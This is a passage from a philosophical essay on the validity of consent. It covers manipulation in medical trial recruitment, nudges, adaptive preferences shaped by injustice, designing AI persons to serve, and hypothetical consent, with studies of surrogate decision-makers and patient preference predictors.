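Mandava and Millum apply this to medical research. Some mothers in the Gambia told interviewers they had enrolled their children in an influenza vaccine trial because they saw other mothers joining. Suppose researchers took advantage of this in a new study by picking enthusiastic women to speak first at the information sessions. They would be manipulating the other mothers, but those mothers would know the relevant facts and could still refuse, so their consent could be valid.

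In a malaria trial, medical students went from house to house in a community where people rarely refuse a visitor anything. The students were surprised that people agreed to join before hearing the whole explanation. Some women were reluctant to be interviewed but didn't say so because they thought it would be disrespectful. Mandava and Millum consider a case in which the students learned about the custom and kept recruiting in people's homes, perhaps waiting to be let in before explaining why they had come. They conclude that the students would have acted wrongly, but that the consent could still be valid because refusing would have been a reasonable option.

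This reasoning is too hasty, because someone who agrees before hearing the explanation may not know what she is agreeing to. A woman who says yes because it is rude to refuse a guest may not realise that she is deciding whether to take part in research. Millum's own conditions, proposed with Bromwich, require her to know that she is giving consent and how to refuse it. The mothers at the information session at least knew that they were making a decision about a trial.

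Manipulation that leaves consent valid still needs to be justified, and Mandava and Millum think it sometimes can be. Australia's parliament required cigarette companies to use plain olive-green packets because young people find the colour unappealing. The colour of a packet is no reason to smoke or not to smoke, but many people accept the policy because education alone doesn't reduce smoking by much. In part of northern Ghana, researchers cannot work without the local chief's approval, which strongly influences whether people enrol. If people enrol only because they feel bound to respect his wishes, researchers manipulate them by asking him first, but a sufficiently important study could justify it. If people trust his judgement about what is good for the community, and he deserves that trust, they are using a sensible shortcut and there is nothing to justify.

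Dr Khan has no such excuse. If his trial offered patients something valuable, such as care they couldn't otherwise afford, he could probably recruit them by telling them about it. Mandava and Millum conclude that he should ignore his colleague's advice, but on their view any patients he recruits by following it have still validly consented.

### Nudging a patient towards yes

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for a deliberate but non-coercive influence that steers people towards better choices. A surgeon might nudge a patient by quoting an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate. He has to present the figures one way or the other, so some people think it isn't manipulative to choose the more persuasive version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed underground train. He can't avoid bumping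 into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

Writers on public policy commonly use three tests for an acceptable nudge. It should be easy to resist without special willpower or psychological expertise. It should be transparent enough that an alert person could notice it. And it should leave the person's reasoning fairly reliable. Kiener argued in 2021 that these tests do not show when a nudge makes a patient's consent involuntary.

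His first case adapts a real one. Betty has early cervical cancer, which surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses surgery because she feels well and thinks people with cancer look ill. She is also racist and does not trust her doctor, who is black. Kiener adds that she believes almost anything she hears from white men of her own religious community. The doctor therefore sends in a nurse who is a white man from that community, who tells her only that she should take the medical evidence seriously and then decide for herself. The nudge fails all three tests because Betty doesn't notice the arrangement, couldn't resist it if she tried, and listens to the nurse for a terrible reason.

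If Betty now agrees to surgery merely because she thinks the nurse wants her to, Kiener accepts that her consent may be invalid. But if she looks at the evidence, sees how stubborn she has been, and agrees because the operation will save her life, her consent is surely valid, even though the nurse's hidden influence led her to consider the evidence. This counts heavily against the idea that influence voids consent simply because it is hidden. It would be different if the nurse had drawn her attention only to the evidence in favour of surgery.

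In the second case, Alan publicly maintains that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he is squeamish and has never volunteered. Carl, a researcher who thinks Alan is a hypocrite, secretly arranges to appear with him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan immediately sees what Carl is doing. He is an experienced interviewee and could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. The nudge passes all three tests, yet Kiener thinks Alan's consent is void because Carl set a trap for him, cut short his deliberation, and broke a researcher's duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision.

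Kiener keeps the tests but uses them differently. He treats being hard to resist as only a rough sign of illegitimate control. A nudge passes the transparency test if the doctor could reveal it without giving the patient good reason to resent it. An influence fails the rationality test if it acts on the decision itself, makes the person's reasoning considerably worse than it would have been, and makes that reasoning serve someone else's ends. In his view, the same requirement underlies all the tests: a doctor must be able to justify to the particular patient how she obtained consent, given what doctors owe their patients.

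Kiener illustrates the requirement with a woman who refuses a vaccine because she believes various conspiracy theories. Her doctor asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda might be a Russian or Chinese plot to weaken Americans' health. If the question makes her realise that her way of thinking could support almost any conclusion, and she abandons it, the doctor has helped her to decide. If she instead adopts the new theory and the doctor encourages her, her consent is void, even if the vaccine is good for her. Kiener contrasts this with the view of Moti Gorin and colleagues, who would allow a nudge that serves a patient's best interests when open discussion cannot overcome her bias.

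Alan's case is less convincing. Mandava and Millum would call it circumstantial manipulation and say that his consent is valid. They seem to be right, because Kiener stipulates that Alan understands the request, sees the trap and knows how to get out of it, which removes most of the grounds for doubt. Kiener relies partly on Owens's view that consent fails when the recipient wrongs someone in obtaining it, which is too broad, as the nightclub humiliation showed. Kiener's verdict would be much more plausible if Alan were a nervous man on television for the first time. Mandava and Millum would presumably still call his consent valid, since he could refuse and suffer some embarrassment, but that is a low standard for agreeing to medical experiments on one's own body.

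Kiener concedes that consent obtained by Carl's methods might be voluntary outside medicine, but he thinks the standard should be higher when the body is at stake and the recipient is a professional with special duties. Such duties distinguish Dr Khan from the Hare Krishna, a difference that Mandava and Millum's account leaves out. Both play on people's wish to please, and both leave them free to walk away. But the Hare Krishna has no particular duty to help strangers think clearly about their donations, whereas Dr Khan's patients are entitled to rely on him for help with the decision he is distorting. The Hare Krishna can therefore keep the money, but if patients join Dr Khan's trial only because he made it hard to disappoint him, he is in a poor position to say that they authorised it.

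Manipulation can be defined too broadly. Sarah Skwire complained that two economists who wrote about manipulative selling were too ready to see manipulation wherever poorer people made choices the economists wouldn't have made. A doctor could do the same with a patient whose decision he dislikes. To show that manipulation voided her consent, he has to identify what the person she consented to did, why she was entitled to better treatment, and how it led her to consent. Showing that she chose oddly or that someone influenced her isn't enough.

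### When nobody means to manipulate

People can manipulate others without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for manipulation that someone aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it. A stricter requirement would make it hard to explain how young children can be manipulative before they can make elaborate plans.

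Software makes it harder to decide whether manipulation requires intention. Suppose a company's system tests different wordings, layouts and times of day for a request, and keeps whichever gets the most people to agree. It could end up with prompts that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, including some familiar tricks of website design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. We could stop requiring intention, or keep requiring it and deny that the system manipulates anyone. We could say that the system manipulates in a looser sense. Or we could follow Klenk and look for a lack of concern about how the influence works, either in the system's operation or in the designers who failed to take care.

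Klenk's approach fits such a system well, because the system selects prompts for their success and not for the reasons they reveal. On Renzo's account, by contrast, there may be no manipulation if nobody intended to interfere with anyone's reasoning. But we can judge whether consent is valid without settling this dispute. Vincent did not consent to the large biopsy needle, although his doctor had done nothing wrong. Likewise, if the winning prompt succeeds because people misread what they are agreeing to, the company does not have their consent, even if no human chose the wording.

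Other prompts may succeed because they reach people late at night, when they are too tired to think. In such cases, it matters who is asking and for what. A shop that gains newsletter subscribers this way takes slight advantage of them. A hospital that uses the same system to recruit patients for a trial is in Dr Khan's position. It can't excuse itself by saying that none of its staff chose the hour, because it told the system to maximise agreement and could have checked why patients were agreeing. The surgeon in Kiener's kidney case could likewise have noticed that the donor was afraid of her uncle.

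## Preferences shaped before the request

In the cases so far, something goes wrong during or shortly before the request for consent. But someone may have shaped what a person wants years earlier. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes a young woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Many women around her do the same. Suppose her husband asks for her share and she says yes. She knows the facts, nobody is threatening or deceiving her, and she sincerely prefers that he eat it. Her agreement seems to meet the usual conditions for consent, yet it is hard to believe that it settles whether he may take her food.

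John Stuart Mill faced the same problem in 1859 when he discussed Mormon polygamy. He condemned the practice but opposed stopping it by force, because it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch objects that Mill writes as if this settled the matter, without asking what had shaped the women's wills.

### When a preference is adaptive

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms it because her options are limited. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) describes the process as unconscious, but Enoch also counts preferences that people knowingly talk themselves into.

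Making the best of a bad situation differs from forming an adaptive preference. Enoch imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she has no great talent for composing, so she chooses philosophy, which she has always preferred to law. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, and would choose it even if she could become a great composer. It is also not adaptive if she changes her mind because she discovers a drawback of composing, such as the strain it would put on her friendships.

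In Mill's example, a woman may agree to become a man's third wife because her community despises unmarried women. If she would still prefer a monogamous marriage, her preferences have not adapted. Enoch thinks she is entitled to keep her best remaining option, however bad the others are. But she has consented only to marrying rather than staying single in that community, and this consent does not excuse the people who left her with that choice. Her consent is more doubtful if she has come to prefer polygamy even to the equal marriage she cannot have.

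Consent can be valid even when it rests on a preference that has adapted to circumstances. A teenager might stop wanting to compose music because the wish makes her unhappy, though her unhappiness has no bearing on whether composing is worthwhile. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it. Her new preference may be irrational in that respect, but it can still be her own. If she lets a friend take her instruments, her consent is valid and the friend has not stolen them.

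### Harmony within the will

Harry Frankfurt argued in an influential 1971 account that whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how her desires fit together now. A Pomona College course page quotes his remarks on the unwilling addict, who takes a drug although he does not want to act on his craving. The addict can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", but someone who endorses the desire she acts on cannot.

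*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) retells Alfred Mele's story of two graduate students, which is a difficult case for this account. Ann is industrious. Beth is not, but she is thriving in her own way. Their dean disapproves, so he hypnotises Beth and gives her values like Ann's. Suppose that both women agree the next morning to take on extra work for him. Beth's desires fit together as well as Ann's do, so Frankfurt has to treat the two agreements alike. But Beth, unlike Ann, is acting on values that the dean chose for her.

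Someone might still ignore the past when judging autonomy because nobody chooses the family that first shapes her. If autonomy required people to create their own values, nobody would have it. Frankfurt avoids this problem, but he has to treat an upbringing that teaches a girl to think the same as one that suppresses all her doubts, provided that she ends up content with her desires. The hungry woman may completely endorse her self-denial. Enoch thinks this makes her less autonomous, since it shows how deeply the oppression has affected her.

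Enoch considers a bleak reply on Frankfurt's behalf, that if nothing in the woman objects to her self-denial, it violates no self and she is as autonomous as anyone. He rejects this mainly because it is so hard to accept. Beth's case gives a better reason to reject it, because the day before the hypnosis there was a person with other values who could have objected.

### An acceptable history

In Enoch's summary of John Christman's 1991 view, the test is whether a person would endorse her preferences if she reflected on what had caused them. Preferences from an ordinary upbringing usually pass, since most people can think about their parents' influence without rejecting everything they learned. Beth's may fail once she hears about the hypnosis. But she would be reflecting with the mind the dean changed, and if he was thorough, she may be grateful to him for curing her laziness. Likewise, the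 hungry woman would judge her society's teaching by standards it taught her. Enoch makes a similar objection to Christman's later account, which also relies on the person's own critical reflection.

Mele's account does not depend on Beth's approval. As Bales explains it, an outside influence is illegitimate if it compels someone to have a desire, and harmless if it merely causes her to have it. The dean compels Beth because hypnosis bypasses her capacities for controlling her mental life. Mele also asks whether a person could in practice shed the desire. Most people cannot shed their desires for food and warmth, but these are a small part of what they want, and they develop many other desires using their own judgement.

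Very young children are harder to fit into this account because they have few capacities that anyone could bypass. For them, much depends on whether they can later give up what they have learned. Most parents would pass this test, but a sect that raises its children so that they can never seriously doubt its teachings would fail it, even if it treated them kindly.

So Mele explains the overnight change better than Frankfurt or Christman does. He is less helpful about the hungry woman, who may have formed her preference gradually, using her own judgement in a place that rewarded only one conclusion. She might even lose that preference if she moved away.

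### Injustice as the cause

Enoch thinks injustice is what matters in the hungry woman's case. He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy, sovereignty (having the last word on a matter) and "nonalienation" (living by one's own deep commitments). Consent matters because people need it for both. The woman has the last word about her food, but her commitment to going without comes from a social order that routinely violates her rights. If she acts on it, she lets her oppressors shape her life through what she wants. Enoch concludes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person helped form it in the appropriate way.

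The preference of the fox in Aesop's fable is autonomous in this respect because nobody wronged him by growing the grapes out of reach. It would not be if someone had taken away grapes within his reach that he was entitled to.

Enoch objects to how the woman's preference was formed, not to what she prefers. In a society that did not expect this sacrifice, someone might give up food for her husband purely out of love, and her choice could be autonomous. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still not be fully hers.

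Whether injustice makes a preference less autonomous depends on how it shaped that preference. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room that contains little except a piano. He comes to love playing and continues after his release. The kidnapping caused this preference, but the preference still seems to be his own. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly how this case differs from those in which injustice does undermine autonomy. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. He allows that a person can later make a preference undermined by injustice her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

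The proposal gives the right result about Beth, whom the dean clearly wronged, and it doesn't count a decent upbringing as reducing autonomy. But suppose a stroke had changed Beth's values overnight. Nobody would have wronged her, yet her agreement to the extra work would be almost as doubtful. Enoch can accept this, because he presents injustice as only one of several things that reduce autonomy. Mele's account can cover the stroke.

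Enoch concludes that if the teenager gave up music because someone lied to her about her talent, her permission to take her instruments may lack the full force of consent. He calls this conclusion dangerous. He thinks it holds whoever takes the instruments, although a friend who knows nothing about the lie may not be to blame. This seems to conflict with his later view that an innocent bodyguard can rely on a contract that a threat brought about. The two views are compatible if we consider how each wrong affected its victim. Goodguy still uses his own values to decide how to deal with the threat, whereas the lie changed the values the teenager would have used to decide.

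### The charge of disrespect

A woman who chooses to become a third wife may say that she knows what she wants and that nobody else is entitled to discount it. If philosophers call her preference nonautonomous, they seem to insult someone who has already suffered an injustice.

Enoch replies that he is not questioning her agency or her responsibility for what she does. The fault lies in her situation, and often in the people who put her there. He also compares two friends who want help with a somewhat foolish project. We have reason to help the first because the project is part of the life he is making for himself. We have less reason to help the second, who wants it only because of injustices other people did to him, and saying so does not insult him.

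This deals with the insult but leaves a more practical complaint. Even if nobody blames the woman, her agreement now counts for less than other people's. If injustice shaped what most women in her community want but not what the men want, the rule takes some of the power to consent away from only the women, who are the people it should protect.

Enoch qualifies his conclusion. He holds that a preference's unjust origin is not in itself a reason to interfere, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a woman's preferences have adapted or she is making the best of bad options. He also accepts that overriding her choice would violate her sovereignty, but leaves the question of how much weight that should have to later work. His conclusion is easiest to accept when applied to people who benefit from her agreement. A husband who takes his wife's food cannot defend himself by saying that she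 wanted him to have it, but a stranger who forced her to eat would still be overriding her choice.

### How attention can redeem a preference

Injustice can also lead people to preferences that seem entirely their own. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), Pettigrew describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who takes pride in not needing help. He cannot stop the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them, and he would now choose to do so even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression produced this adaptive preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices the man bases on it nonautonomous.

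Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, where both sexes come to want the roles they are offered. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether these preferences are suspect, but on Enoch's view, whether they are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch can answer that some injustices do not depend on what their victims want. A society that bars women from most occupations, for example, wrongs them even if they are happy to stay out. The circularity is a more serious problem if nobody is barred or penalised and the only complaint is about the preferences themselves.

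In his 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew proposes that when pressure has shaped a preference, whether consent based on it is effective depends on how the pressure did so. His main example is Holt, who has never wanted children. Society punishes childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt gives in and has a child. Looking after the child then changes how Holt sees being a parent. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem like a way to bond, and correcting the child's behaviour seems less like a confrontation and more like helping someone discover who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective.

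He compares Holt to M, a woman in a famous example of Iris Murdoch's. M thinks her daughter-in-law D is good-hearted but unpolished and undignified. After thinking carefully about D for longer, M comes to see her as "refreshingly simple" and spontaneous. Holt and M each change their view of something by paying attention to the thing itself.

Pettigrew contrasts this with the host from a bullying family who gives away his ornament. The host's selfless preferences protect him from punishment, and he did not reach them by considering what other people's wishes are worth. In another example, a seriously ill patient agrees to a risky operation because she has learned from every film, lesson and political discussion that a life without work is worthless. She was free to think, but her society kept other ways of thinking from her. Holt had the experience needed to form a different view and the freedom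 to reach it, which hypnosis would have removed.

This also helps explain Enoch's piano case. The kidnapper provided the piano, but the prisoner came to love it by playing it. The activist likewise learned to value working with others by doing so. In each case, injustice brought someone into contact with something they then came to value because of its own merits.

But attention can go wrong under pressure. Holt cannot send the child back, and the people around Holt would condemn any regret, so Holt has a strong motive to find parenthood rewarding. Pettigrew mentions no comparable pressure on M. If Holt has been making the best of things, the preference for a second child is closer to the host's generosity. That depends largely on whether close attention could have led Holt to decide that the games really were dull. Holt's later change of heart does not validate the agreement to have the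 first child, which Holt gave only to escape the penalties.

### Beings made to agree

Some philosophers have asked what would follow if a maker chose all of someone's desires in advance. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, discuss Douglas Adams's comic example of a cow that wants to be eaten and tells the diners so. One diner is appalled, but his friends tell him that this is better than eating a cow that has not consented.

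Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* that creating this particular cow would probably be wrong, but he defends making artificial people who love doing our chores. He imagines a machine that builds someone who enjoys washing laundry as much as we enjoy a good meal. Natural selection might one day produce people with unusual tastes, and we would not call them less free than ourselves. If the machine made an exact duplicate of such a person, he argues, the duplicate would be just as free. He thinks people resist this because they confuse design with brainwashing, which overrides desires someone already has, whereas the launderer never had any others. He adds that a real person could reflect on her love of laundry and give it up, and that making her continue would then be wrong.

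Schwitzgebel and Garza reply by imagining two conscious space probes. The makers of Sun Probe give it an overwhelming desire to fly into the Sun for science, and it sets off as soon as it wakes. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets others who live differently, and gradually decides to become a solar scientist. It eventually makes the same flight for the same reasons and with the same joy. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that Second Probe chooses more autonomously because it had time to explore other values. Petersen may still be right that an inborn desire is no freer when it comes from evolution than when it comes from an engineer, but neither origin gives a person the chance to test that desire against others.

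Bales considers AI systems that matter morally and have no desires except to serve people. Such a system wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. On Mele's account, its makers have compelled it to want this, because it has no other desires that could lead it to change. Bales prefers to say that the makers disrespect its agency by making everything it wants depend on what they want. One could object that they do not harm the servant, since it would otherwise not exist and its life is happy. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, also denies that a servant's delight would make it acceptable to design a class of servile persons.

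These are mainly arguments about whether to create such beings. Once they exist, what they want still matters. Petersen thinks that if the laundry ran out, we should give the launderers some unnecessarily dirty clothes. A servant's agreement could therefore be good evidence of what would please it. But if its makers have ensured that it will always agree, they cannot treat its agreement as an independent decision to release them from a duty. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly doubt that the cow can consent, because it has had no real opportunity to discover other values. Second Probe has had that opportunity, so its agreement to the flight could authorise its launch.

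## Whether a predictable yes is enough

Asking for consent can look like a formality when the yes is predictable. "Predictable" can mean that the person receiving consent can foresee the yes, or that the person giving it can foresee what will follow. It can also mean that nobody has asked, but the person would say yes if someone did.

A person can give valid consent without much foresight, as the drug trials discussed earlier show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view that a patient can validly consent even to a treatment that may change what she cares about, provided she knows how little she understands and wants the treatment anyway. Foresight is also not enough to make consent valid. A mugger's victim can predict what will happen if she hands over her wallet or refuses far better than a volunteer in a drug trial can predict what the drug will do, but only the volunteer's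 consent is valid.

A recipient can also be wrong about what a person would say if asked. A man may feel sure that his neighbour would lend him a ladder when the neighbour would refuse. The case for not asking requires both that the person would agree and that the recipient has good grounds for thinking so.

### When nobody can ask

The case for relying on a predictable yes is strongest when the person can't be asked. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) begins with a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion, and she cannot give it. Almost everyone thinks they may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch adds an example based on one of Mill's. Someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a bystander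 who doesn't speak his language holds him back. He struggles, but he would have changed his plans if he had known the bridge was unsafe.

Doctors often say that they have an unconscious patient's "presumed consent". The encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings of this phrase. The first is that she has presumably agreed already, without saying so. This is a fiction, because silence expresses consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, and no such convention applies to people who don't carry a card refusing emergency care. The second is that she would presumably agree if she were able to decide. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why her hypothetical agreement should matter to the doctors.

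The same phrase appears in debates about taking organs from people who die without having objected. A government could defend that policy without mentioning consent, by arguing that the recipients gain a great deal and the dead lose little.

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who are awake, because some experiments work only if the subjects don't know what is going on. In one, a researcher dropped papers in front of strangers in a shopping centre to see who would help. In another, participants thought they were in a general health review, but the researchers were interested only in their drinking. Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were giving another volunteer electric shocks as part of a study of learning. He was really studying obedience, the shocks were fake, and the other volunteer was his accomplice.

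Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, looks for a way to tell which of these deceptions are acceptable. C. D. Herrera had suggested that deception is less troubling if people agree in advance to being deceived, as patients do in a placebo trial. But researchers cannot ask shoppers for permission to drop papers in front of them without spoiling the experiment. Wilson therefore starts from what he calls counterfactual consent, which has two conditions:

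1. The person consents.
2. She is not ignorant of any fact that would have made her withhold her consent.

Suppose a colleague asks to put your photograph "on the website", and you agree because you think he means your department's, but he means another one. You have given counterfactual consent only if you would have been just as happy with the other website. This condition is much like Dougherty's requirement that there be no undiscovered deal-breaker.

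The shoppers never agreed to anything, so Wilson drops the first condition when judging deception. He calls a deception "counterfactual-defeating" if the truth would have made the person refuse, and "counterfactual-compatible" if it would not. Researchers need a special justification for the defeating kind. The compatible kind is acceptable in itself, though the study may still be too dangerous or wrong for some other reason.

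Researchers can collect evidence about which kind they are using. They can describe the whole experiment to similar people and ask if they would take part, or question the subjects afterwards. Milgram reported that 83.7 per cent of his subjects were glad to have taken part. Wilson is cautious about such figures, since people who have just learned that a researcher deceived them may not answer candidly. Even if a poll is favourable, a few subjects might have refused had they known the whole experiment, and he suggests letting them withdraw their data.

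Another weakness of Milgram's figure is that people are often glad afterwards about things they would have refused beforehand. Even polling people in advance could mislead if they were told that the shocks were fake. A volunteer who knew this might happily agree to press the switches, but her answer would not show whether she was willing to go through the experiment believing that she was hurting someone. It would be better to ask people in advance whether they would accept being deceived in exactly this way.

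Wilson's test is most convincing about the dropped papers, but that may be because the researchers imposed so little on anyone. He also imagines researchers who promise to stop observing people when they leave the laboratory, then follow them home and watch through the window. He condemns this because the subjects would probably have refused. But if the researchers had picked someone who wouldn't have minded, it still seems that they should have asked him. Wilson can say that they wronged him by watching without permission rather than by deceiving him. But then they needed his permission even though he would have given it, at least when they could have asked him.

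### Living by one's commitments and having the final say

Enoch tries to explain why hypothetical consent seems to matter for the unconscious patient but not in other cases. He begins with two objections to giving it any weight. One is that a power, such as the power to consent, has no effect until someone uses it. Water that would have been available in other circumstances does nothing for a thirsty person, and consent that someone would have given seems equally useless.

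The other objection is that hypothetical consent is idle, because the reasons behind it do all the work. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the transfusion, it runs:

1. The doctors may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
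4. So the doctors may give the transfusion because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares the case to explanations in science. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, the substance's solubility best explains that effect. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved life or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whatever her reason, then what matters to them is that she would have agreed.

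This only shows that hypothetical consent *could* matter. To show that it does, Enoch compares unconscious patients who need the same transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse it on religious grounds. Another would refuse only because needles terrify him, a fear he considers a nuisance and would like to be rid of. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the man who fears needles. Treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, even if survival would be just as good for her.

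Both patients would have said no, so a forecast of their answers cannot explain the difference. Rationality cannot explain it either, because we can suppose that a perfectly rational person would have neither the fear nor the faith. Enoch's explanation draws on Frankfurt's idea that people endorse some of their desires and feel alienated from others. Unlike overriding the man's fear, going against the Christian Scientist's faith is an assault on her self, because her faith is part of who she takes herself to be.

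The hypothetical consent that matters here is therefore consent under conditions that bring out a person's deep commitments and filter out desires she does not identify with. She may say something different if she actually wakes up. Enoch's hardest case is a Christian Scientist who is as devout as any other but who, if awake, would give in to temptation and ask for the blood. Enoch is unsure what the doctors should do when this man is unconscious. He suspects the case falls between those of the firm believer and the ordinary patient, in which case both the man's commitments and his likely answer matter.

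Enoch then asks why actual consent matters, since hypothetical consent can stand in for it only if it serves the same purpose. To answer, he draws the distinction between nonalienation and sovereignty that he later applied to adaptive preferences. In his example of sovereignty, his daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass him the salt at a family dinner. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, and he can still shape his own life without it. But the decision is his because it is his body and his dinner. If he asks for the salt, the fact that he would have decided differently under better conditions does not justify refusing him.

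Hypothetical consent can therefore protect nonalienation, because doctors can treat a sleeping patient in keeping with her commitments, but it cannot protect sovereignty, which depends on the decision she actually makes. If a person refuses sex, nobody can excuse having sex with her by claiming that she would have agreed in other circumstances. For the same reason, a government that perfectly matched its subjects' deepest commitments without letting them decide would still be a dictatorship.

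The distinction is convincing, but Enoch applies it too broadly in the case of the man who fears needles. He writes that if this patient refuses while awake and then loses consciousness, the main problem with giving him the blood has been solved. But the man already used his final say when he refused, and it would be strange if his doctors could get around that refusal by waiting for him to faint. Enoch's verdict is easier to accept if the man was unconscious when he arrived and nobody had asked him.

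### How well anyone can predict the answer

Most American states tell doctors to consult a surrogate, usually a close relative, when a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions. The surrogate is supposed to decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. Researchers can test how well people answer the factual question.

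The best-known figures come from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006), a systematic review of 16 studies. In these studies, people said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and their surrogates guessed their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time, across 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of people. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

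Accuracy also depended on the situation. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the surrogates in the review were 79 per cent accurate for decisions about the patient's current health but only 58 per cent accurate for decisions about dementia. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71 per cent for surrogates in its own collection of studies, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

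Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on a crude generalisation about Americans, with no information about the individual patient. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent, so knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no advantage.

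Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would use surveys to work out what a person would probably want, based on characteristics such as age, religion and education. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version based on machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from information likely to be in medical records, and one from richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

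Some critics think that predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people ignores her as an individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed to meet this worry by further training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, health records or interview answers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to the proposal's many critics. The team had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, but they cite a model personalised from interviews that predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, which approaches the consistency of people's own answers two weeks apart.

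Other tests have had mixed results. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer, and each chose between two treatments in 48 questions. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score about 50. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what is possible. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models did little or no better at predicting a person's moral decisions after seeing 20 examples of them. A simple neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82 per cent, so the examples evidently contained enough information about the person, but the language models did not use it.

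An overall accuracy figure can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. A later paper on stroke, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reports how 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about a drug that dissolves blood clots. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices with 96 per cent accuracy. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who guessed yes every time would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, a statistic that runs from 0 for no agreement beyond chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18.

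A doctor who treats everyone without asking, because almost everyone would agree, will nearly always give people what they want. But she will also treat a few people against their will, and they are the people a consent requirement protects.

### If the forecast were perfect

Better models may close much of this gap, but nobody will be able to show that they have closed it completely. Earp and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check a prediction with a patient who never recovers, and one who does recover may no longer think as she did before. Preferences also change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unexpectedly changed their minds about end-of-life care.

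Suppose a machine could always predict what a person would say if asked. For unconscious patients, this would be much better than relying on relatives, who are wrong a third of the time. But doctors would also need to know whether the predicted answer expressed something the patient stood by. The machine would correctly predict that the man who fears needles would refuse, and on Enoch's view the doctors could treat him anyway.

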